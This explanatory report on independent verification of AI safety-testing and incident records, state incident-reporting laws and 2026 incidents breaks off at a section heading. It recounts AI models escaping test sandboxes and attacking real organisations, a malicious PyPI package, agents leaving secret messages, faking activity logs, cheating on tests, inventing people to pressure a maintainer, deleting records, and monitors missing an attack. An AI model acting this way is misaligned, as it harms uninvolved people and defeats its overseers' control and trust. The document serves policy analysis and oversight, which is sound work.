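# Independent verification of AI developers' safety-testing and incident records

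## The records and the people who handle them

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm. A test might examine whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or evade the controls its makers have set. The companies also record incidents in which a model or its safeguards failed. Governments, customers and the public need these testing and incident records to judge how dangerous a model is, but the companies write nearly all of them. In independent verification, people outside the company check whether the records are true and complete.

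So far, independent verification has mostly relied on private agreements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts that developers negotiate individually, on terms the public rarely sees. US states have begun to add legal duties. California and New York were the first to require large developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents. Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Those audits start in 2028.

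### Developers, evaluations and incidents

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It counts as a large frontier developer, with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same two thresholds. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that better algorithms could let a developer reach the same abilities with fewer operations. Brundage and colleagues instead define a frontier system by its performance, as one no more than a year behind the best.

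A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. One common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise, in which staff hide secret information on a machine in a simulated network and tell the model to break in and fetch it. Each attempt, called a run, produces a transcript of what the model wrote and did.

Suppose an invented company, Larkspur, tests a new model on 40 such tasks, with five attempts at each. Its evaluation record would contain the prompts, the transcripts, the exact model version, a note that staff left the product's safety filters on, and a score sheet showing 14 tasks solved. It would conclude that the model solved 35 per cent of the tasks, well below the 50 per cent at which Larkspur's own rules require extra safeguards. These details matter because small changes can alter the result. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report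 from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, warns that models can react strongly to slight changes in wording, and that anyone repeating a test may need the original prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical model.

An incident is an event in which a model or its safeguards failed. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found an unknown flaw in software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) concluded that the models were looking for the answers to the test. In a smaller, hypothetical incident at Larkspur, a model finds a password in a configuration file during a test and opens a staff server it should never have reached. The incident record would hold the server logs, the transcript, the time an engineer cut the connection, the names of everyone the company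 told, and the team's view of the cause. State laws require companies to report only a narrow class of incidents, called critical safety incidents, so a record like this one may never leave the company.

### The documents that come out

Six documents matter for what follows. The public and official ones in this table follow the rules in California and Illinois.

| Document | What it contains | Who reads it | Public? |
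|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation record | Set-up, prompts, transcripts, scores and conclusions of a test | The developer's staff, contractors on the test, outsiders the developer admits | No |
| Transparency report | Basic facts about a new model; from large developers, also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Anyone | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Assessments of the danger from the developer's own use of its models, normally every three months | The state's emergency agency | No |
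| Incident record | Logs, transcripts, timeline and analysis of cause | The developer's staff and advisers | No |
| Incident report | The date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a short plain description | The state's emergency agency; in Illinois also the Attorney General | No |
| Audit report (Illinois only) | Findings on compliance, deviations, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest, with the lead auditor's signature | The developer in full; state officials in redacted form | A summary and a redacted copy |

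Developers usually do not need to write a separate transparency report, because both states accept a system card, the long description many developers already publish with a new model. A developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security or the public. It must then describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

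The last row means that, in practice, the auditor may be the only outsider who has read all the material unredacted. The Illinois General Assembly gives the auditor access to unredacted material, but the copy of the audit report that goes to the state is redacted, and so is the copy that officials may ask to see.

### Five jobs

A trustworthy public statement about a test depends on five separate jobs. Compiling is gathering the evidence and writing the record. Attesting is signing that the record is true and complete, and answering for it if it is not. Filing is delivering the record to an authority under a legal duty. Verifying is checking the record, which someone other than the developer does, and the fifth job is overseeing the verifier, which falls to a further body. People easily confuse these jobs, partly because one firm can do several of them, but Larkspur's 35 per cent shows why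 they need to be kept separate.

Larkspur's staff compiled the record with the contractor that built the test network. Partway through, the contractor's server crashed and deleted all the runs on eight tasks. The scoring script counted the missing runs as failures, and the crash log stayed on the contractor's machine. Nobody lied, but the record now lacks 40 transcripts and has no note of the gap.

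Larkspur's head of safety then attests to it. She has read the conclusion and trusts the team. If the figure later proves wrong, she may be well protected. Both state legislatures forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they make an exception for a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

Larkspur already uses the model internally, so it next reports the result in its quarterly summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. A company lawyer could send the summary, or Larkspur could pay a filing vendor, an outside firm that prepares and submits its reports. Either could submit a wrong number on time and in the right form, and the receipt would prove only that the summary arrived.

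The auditor is the first person with a reason to count the transcripts. Forty tasks at five attempts each should give 200, but she finds 160. She asks for the crash log and recalculates the score. If the model had solved all eight lost tasks, it would have scored 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent, which is over Larkspur's threshold. The true score may still be below 50 per cent, but the company can't show that from its records, so it has to repeat the runs.

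A less thorough auditor would have signed off after finding that the score sheet matched the summary. Only someone who inspects the auditor's working papers would notice that the check stopped there, so the fifth job is to inspect them. Whoever does this job needs the power to act on a bad audit, for example by withdrawing the auditor's licence.

### Who does this work now

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run most of the tests and compile most of the records. Contractors build test environments for developers and help run them, as Irregular does for Anthropic. Non-profit evaluators study models and companies from outside, though staff at METR, the best known, sometimes work inside the companies. Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and, according to Brundage and colleagues,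 found problems that developers then fixed. CAISI has no regulatory authority, as King notes, so it cannot order a developer to do anything. State filings go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in Illinois. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

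An independent verification organization, or IVO, is a private body that a government approves or licenses to verify AI developers or their models. These organizations exist mainly in proposals. The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July 2026, would create a federal licence for IVOs and a new Under Secretary of Commerce to oversee them.

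### Evaluation, verification and audit

"Third-party testing" can refer to evaluation, verification or auditing. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organization behind it. Running Larkspur's 40 tasks is an example. Verification checks whether a particular claim is true, for example by counting the transcripts or confirming a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence against a set standard. It ends in a signed opinion, normally includes verification and may include new tests.

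One organization can both test models and review developers' own assessments. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and also reviewed risk assessments that companies had written themselves, including one of Anthropic's. Testing produces new evidence about a model, while a reviewer judges evidence that someone else produced. A good result from one doesn't remove the need for the other, because a new test can show that a model is weak at hacking without revealing that 40 transcripts are missing from the developer's record of an earlier test.

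The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes outsiders who confirm a developer's existing work from outsiders who test the model with their own methods. It adds a third group, specialists who design or run tests that the developer lacks the skill or staff for. Their help is valuable, but it is part of compiling the records, and a contractor who helped build a test is badly placed to verify it.

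### Following the rules, and having good ones

In a compliance audit, the auditor checks whether a developer did what the law or its own frontier AI framework requires. The framework is the developer's published document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In an adequacy assessment, the auditor judges whether the developer's safety measures are good enough, regardless of what the framework requires.

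According to the note in Larkspur's record, staff tested the models with the safety filters on. Larkspur's framework requires this, so a compliance auditor would have nothing to report on that point. An assessor of adequacy would object, because a test with the filters on measures only what the filters let through. Someone who stole the model, or found a way round the filters, would have all of its abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic both switch such protections off in their hacking tests for this reason. Larkspur therefore passes the compliance audit but fails the adequacy assessment. A company with very demanding rules might instead skip one of three promised test rounds and break its framework, even though its safeguards remain sound.

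Illinois requires only the compliance audit, although its auditors must also examine the developer's internal controls. The FRONTIER Act would use both kinds. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit against its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess adequacy. The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. King compares the two kinds of audit to marking an essay, where a glance shows whether the student answered the question but judging the argument takes real work.

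Judging whether safeguards are adequate is more demanding than checking compliance, and more open to dispute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets the benchmark for an IVO, which is that safeguards must be strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could agree on every fact in the record and still disagree about whether a model meets that benchmark. Compliance is easier to settle, but checking it rewards companies that promise little.

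### Why the developer's word is not enough

The obvious reason to verify these records independently is that developers have money at stake. A developer decides whether a model is safe to release while competing to release it, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes a June 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees wrote that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Given these incentives, a reader cannot tell a candid record from a flattering one by looking at it, although the incentives don't prove that any particular record is false.

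There is more concrete evidence that honest developers can also be wrong about their own tests. After OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking evaluations. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of real organizations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that they did. If anyone had asked in June whether such a thing had happened, Anthropic could have said no in good faith. Self-checking deserves some credit, since the company found the problem and published it, but outside readers had only its word that there were no other incidents.

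Publishing everything would not solve this, because some of the evidence has to stay confidential. A full account of how testers got dangerous biological advice out of a model would help others do the same. Details of safeguards help people defeat them, and transcripts can expose victims. Anthropic promised one lightly redacted transcript and held back the rest to protect the organizations its models had attacked. Much of the evidence that can be published is hard for a lay reader to use. A published score seldom comes with enough detail to show under what conditions the developer ran the test, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

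The Hugging Face incident shows how much outsiders can learn from published reports. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a long technical report on what its models had done. It disclosed much more than the law would have required, but Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* still listed things the company had not disclosed. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The public cannot check that statement, but it comes from people who saw the material and do not work for OpenAI.

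For a thorough inquiry, METR wants outsiders to be able to read complete transcripts, interview staff, search the training data and run the models themselves, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. None of that could go on a public website. Brundage and colleagues would instead give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a summary or redacted version.

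## Deciding which incidents must be reported

OpenAI published its account of the Hugging Face break-in voluntarily. California already required frontier developers to report certain incidents, but a state official said in August 2026 that this one did not qualify. Developers must report an incident only if it fits a legal definition, and they are usually the first to judge whether it does. If a developer decides that it doesn't, the state may never learn of the incident.

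### Who must report, and how quickly

Three US states have passed reporting laws, but only California's SB 53 already applies. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and most provisions of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires developers to report incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how they can comply. The table also includes the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

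| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain description, any link to internal use |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Any frontier developer | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred, or after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Same as California |
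| Illinois, SB 315 | Any frontier developer | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Same as California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Relevant information about the incident and possible remedies; the Code adds the chain of events and the root cause |
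| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Any frontier developer | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Date, why the event qualifies, any link to internal use, and whatever else regulations require |

All four American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In that case, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police.

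The event that starts the reporting period can matter more than the period's length. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company, finds a transcript on 3 March that strongly suggests a reportable incident, and confirms the cause on 24 March. California's 15 days run from discovery, which Larkspur could date to 24 March, allowing it to report on 8 April. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), New York's period also starts when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The transcript would probably be enough, so the report would be due on 6 March. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed 15 days and a duty limited to definite incidents, before legislative leaders won the stricter terms.

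The state duties apply to every frontier developer, including those below the $500 million revenue threshold. However, the Illinois penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller company that concealed an incident would break the Illinois law without risking a fine for it.

Article 55 of the AI Act (European Union, 2024) lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) bases the deadline for a provider's first report on the type of harm. A provider has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The provider then sends updates at least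 every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The Act's definition is narrower than this list of deadlines might suggest. The European Commission (2025) quotes it in draft guidance on a parallel duty for high-risk systems. It covers a malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It does not include near misses. Whether a break-in like the one at Hugging Face counts would probably depend on what data the intruders reached and what damage followed.

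### The four kinds of critical safety incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. Three of the definition's four categories apply only if someone has been harmed.

One category concerns model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Unauthorized access to the weights, or their modification or theft, must be reported only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole a complete frontier model and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws, even if it discovered it within the hour.

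Another type of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The California Legislature defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

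Loss of control of a model also counts, but again only if it causes death or bodily injury. The legislature did not define loss of control, so the phrase could mean anything from a model that copies itself to outside servers to one that continues after a command to stop.

The deception category doesn't require an injury. The model must use deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and must do so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Larkspur might have to report an incident in which a model hides its work from a monitor during an ordinary coding job, but not one in which Larkspur told the model to hide its work to test whether it could.

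According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for the bill's final hearing, late amendments made to address opponents' concerns limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that actually result in harm. Other changes removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

### What happened at Hugging Face

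OpenAI had confined the models it was testing to a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to have no route to the open internet. The escape and the attack on Hugging Face happened in June and July 2026.

Hugging Face found and stopped the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. It described more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The public did not yet know whose system had carried out the attack. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed a different incident, in which an unreleased model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. On 21 July it announced that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had driven the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg reported that three models were involved. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been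 in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

Later accounts suggested that the incident was larger and lasted longer. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents (copies of the models working on their own) found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI also acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. Reuters has since linked the company to another incident that month, in which agents hijacked a German website.

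### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Soon after the July disclosures, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the case against the shared state definition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They ruled out the three categories that require harm. In the catastrophic-risk category, the harm requirement decided the outcome. The models had mounted a cyberattack without human direction and had evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct the legislature listed. But no one had died, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

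The remaining possible ground for reporting was deception. The models had got around the restrictions and tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers, and Arnold and Llerena accept that this may count as deceiving the company. They also offer an innocent reading, in which the models were just using every available means to solve the task. In July, the public record did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they did.

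The law's deception condition now looks easier to meet than it did in July. METR and Redwood Research's review, published on 26 August, found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. Faking a log is hard to describe as merely solving the task by every available means. It is also closer to the deception the law covers, because developers use logs to monitor their models. A lawyer for OpenAI could still argue that the agents altered the logs for some reason other than to defeat monitoring.

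The condition about evaluations excludes only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that the company had planned for an attack on a real business, and they consider this condition arguably met.

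They think the hardest condition to satisfy is that the incident materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that can hack on its own is more dangerous than one that can't, but so are most models with improved abilities, and this incident came nowhere near causing mass injury. It is also reasonable to argue that the condition was met, because the legislature named autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and the incident showed that current models will do both without being told to. The law gives no baseline for deciding what counts as a material increase, so a developer and a regulator could study the same logs and disagree in good faith.

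Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow spoke 16 days before the public learned about the faked logs, so his view is a weaker guide to how deception affects reportability than to how the absence of injury does. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

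The case also shows a timing problem. Someone has to investigate to decide whether deception occurred and whether it raised the risk of catastrophe, but Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are meant to supply the information such an investigation needs. New York and Illinois reduce this problem a little by requiring only a reasonable belief. But they keep the same definition, so a developer there could be certain of every fact in the Hugging Face case and still conclude that it need not report.

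### The wider federal definition

The FRONTIER Act uses the same four categories but drops the injury requirement from two of them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and loss of control of the model are critical safety incidents whether or not anyone gets hurt. The deception category keeps all its conditions.

The Hugging Face case would probably qualify as loss of control. OpenAI intended to keep its models off the internet, but they reached it and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face stopped the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own work, so for a time OpenAI didn't know what its models were doing and could not have been controlling them.

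The answer is only probable because the bill, like the state laws, does not define loss of control. OpenAI could argue that the event was a failure of network security and that its engineers could have shut the models down at any moment had they known. Arnold and Llerena warn that "loss of control" is hard to define and arguably does not fit cases like this one. The bill could remove most of the doubt by stating whether escape from a test environment counts.

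If the bill had been law and the case had qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. A report sent on 21 July, the day of its public statement, would have been on time only if OpenAI first had those grounds on 18 July or later. The 72 hours might have started much earlier, with the irregular activity in May, depending on what staff saw.

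### How low to set the threshold

A government would learn of an incident that killed 50 people even without a developer's report. Arnold and Llerena argue that a threshold based on mass harm mostly produces reports about events already in the news, while failures that might have served as warnings remain known only to the company. They would require a report when the information is likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risk. Unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety measures would all qualify. Loss of control or deception would also be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary.

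This would cover the Hugging Face incident, but it requires another judgement from the developer. "Likely to change beliefs about risk" is vaguer than "bodily injury", and a company that wanted to avoid reporting could say it had learned nothing new. Arnold and Llerena propose letting an agency refine the list by regulation and drop kinds of event once people understand them. Another option is to base the rule on a fact that an engineer can check, such as whether a model entered a system its developer had not authorized it to enter. Engineers could normally establish this from the server logs without deciding whether the model was deceptive. Larkspur would then have to report that the model had opened a staff server with a password it found, although nobody was hurt and no outsider was involved.

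A low threshold could produce too many minor reports, but that risk depends on what triggers a report. A rule limited to break-ins at outside organizations would produce few reports, since Anthropic found only three break-ins when it searched its past hacking tests. A rule that covered every attempt to cheat would produce far more, because METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model submitted a screenshot of a fake web app instead of updating the real one. A small state office could easily overlook a serious incident among hundreds of reports like that.

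Short reports place little burden on developers, but they are also less useful. The state laws require little more than a date, a reason and a description, so an official who received such a report about the Hugging Face incident would not learn how strong the sandbox was, what the prompts had encouraged the models to do, how long OpenAI took to notice, or whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first, then a fuller account once the developer has dealt with the emergency or when officials ask for one. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. The EU's Code of Practice already uses staged reporting, which seems better because the government hears about an incident early and the developer has time to analyse it.

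A harder problem is that a duty to report incidents can discourage developers from looking for them. California's deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that never reviews its test transcripts may never have to report anything. Only widening the definition of an incident would strengthen this incentive, because there would be more to find. Arnold and Llerena describe a similar problem with risk assessments. If a duty applies only when a company carries out an assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, the company has a reason to do fewer of them or do them badly. They propose minimum requirements, and would let companies combine and anonymize some reports so that those that search carefully do not suffer for it. The law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission takes the position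 that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### Investigations and proposals since the incident

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure on 3 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. A monitoring duty would partly address the problem of companies not looking for incidents.

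OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack meets this definition. The incident of 20 July, in which a model left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, probably doesn't, since nothing in the public account suggests that it exposed anyone else's secrets. The Larkspur incident wouldn't either, because the model opened only the company's own server. A developer could therefore lose control of a model repeatedly inside its own network and have nothing to report under this definition.

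The request also drew suspicion about OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that monitoring and security rules would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect established ones from competition, but that the protections might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often cannot afford such costs. Kimura's objection applies most to continuous monitoring and stronger security, which need staff and computing power, and much less to a short incident report.

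California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation into the hack. He could find a violation even if the hack did not meet the reporting threshold, because SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have also demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

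The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It can now request information, demand access to a model or order a recall, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can use these powers even if a company has not filed an incident report, so it can ask about events that the developer has judged not reportable.

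OpenAI made its request in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web noted doubts that lawmakers could act in time. When Mission Local later asked the governor's office about the gap in SB 53, a spokesperson replied that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law's yearly review may not lead to such an update, because the definition of a critical safety incident is not among those it must cover. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the review requires the Department of Technology to recommend from 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

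## Compiling the test and incident records

A developer can judge whether an incident is reportable only if someone has recorded what happened. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to compile such records about themselves after models they were testing attacked real people and companies.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

On Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had also reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. Staff searched 141,006 runs in which they believed a model could have got online, and what they found on the first day led them to stop all hacking tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, involving six runs. On Monday 27 July Anthropic notified its contractor Irregular and tried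 to contact the three affected organizations. It had reached only two of them when it published its account on 30 July.

Each incident began with a capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic attributed the unintended internet access to a misunderstanding with Irregular. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It attacked the real company, took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry where programmers get most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned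 about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the target was real.

The earliest of these attacks happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed for about three months, and neither did the two victims Anthropic reached. The law firm Lowenstein points out that here, as in OpenAI's case, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and examined it only after an outside event. Anthropic's transcripts were good enough for staff to find the attacks within a day, but nobody had checked them earlier. Anthropic accepts that live monitoring, or a more thorough review of transcripts and network logs, could have exposed the problem sooner.

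The July count was also too low. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set the search had missed, from tests that also had internet access. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems when it could not abort its task. SecurityWeek identifies Irregular as the contractor in that case too. The corrected total is four incidents in seven runs, and the oldest had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

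Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to read. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is good evidence, but it depends partly on a Claude model's reading of other Claude models' transcripts. A different set of AI monitors that Anthropic tried on the incidents missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

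Outsiders had little chance of spotting the gap. In a letter of 2 September, US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not fully explained what period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could affirm that there were only three incidents. He also asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. A reader who doesn't know how the company chose the runs cannot tell what the total leaves out.

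Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it wrote that the models had mostly mistaken the real systems for part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't reliably act as their developers intend. Researchers later restarted the models from points within the transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily but behaved much the same, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models, and says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. In the later assessment, Anthropic also disclosed that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at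 the company it attacked, a fact missing from the July account.

Some of this resulted from publishing within a week, which was probably still the right choice because the victims needed to know. But a first record will need less correction if it separates what the model did from the developer's view of why it did it.

### What the contractor knew

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organizations during tests with the testing firm Irregular. Irregular could compare runs across the developers, each of which knew only about its own.

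Irregular has published little of what it found. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges "a few interactions" in which unintended internet access led models to take offensive action in the real world. The Record reports that the post added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents. Irregular had earlier declined to say whether there were incidents other than those the three developers had announced.

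The developers' own records depend on Irregular's evidence. OpenAI relied on Irregular's investigation when it reported that one of its models had found and used credentials for a real website. The accounts also appear to differ on how many scenarios were involved. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Irregular traced its customers' disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. The two companies may use "scenario" differently, but an outsider would need the configuration records to find out.

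### When the evaluator has the incident

AISI's incident happened while it was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. The comparison took 122 runs across seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the incident was neither an escape nor the result of a misconfigured connection.

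On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the activity within minutes and found that a model had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, starting on 25 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

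AISI included facts that reflected badly on itself. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It had set up no live monitoring for the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to believe the task had no legitimate solution. AISI also warned that it could not be sure when the model understood it was acting in the real world, a caution missing from Anthropic's first account.

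AISI noticed its incident after three days without prompting from anyone else, much sooner than Anthropic, which took months. Luck may have helped, since the model's use of Tor triggered the alert, and an attack that used only ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer. AISI's summary is milder than its technical report. The summary states that the investigation found no real-world harm and that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances. A diagram from the technical report, reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), shows one example, in which a suspicious member of the public ran the malicious code in an isolated environment and the model briefly had access to that environment.

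AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its testing (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Later that month AISI (2026) published an analysis of how failures in the models' alignment had contributed to the incident. Anthropic analysed the incident separately, so readers can compare the evaluator's explanation with the developer's.

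Other evaluators also had to search their own records. METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents and has discussed reviewing AISI's. It reported on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence of models hacking third parties during its own tests (METR, 2026).

### Who should compile

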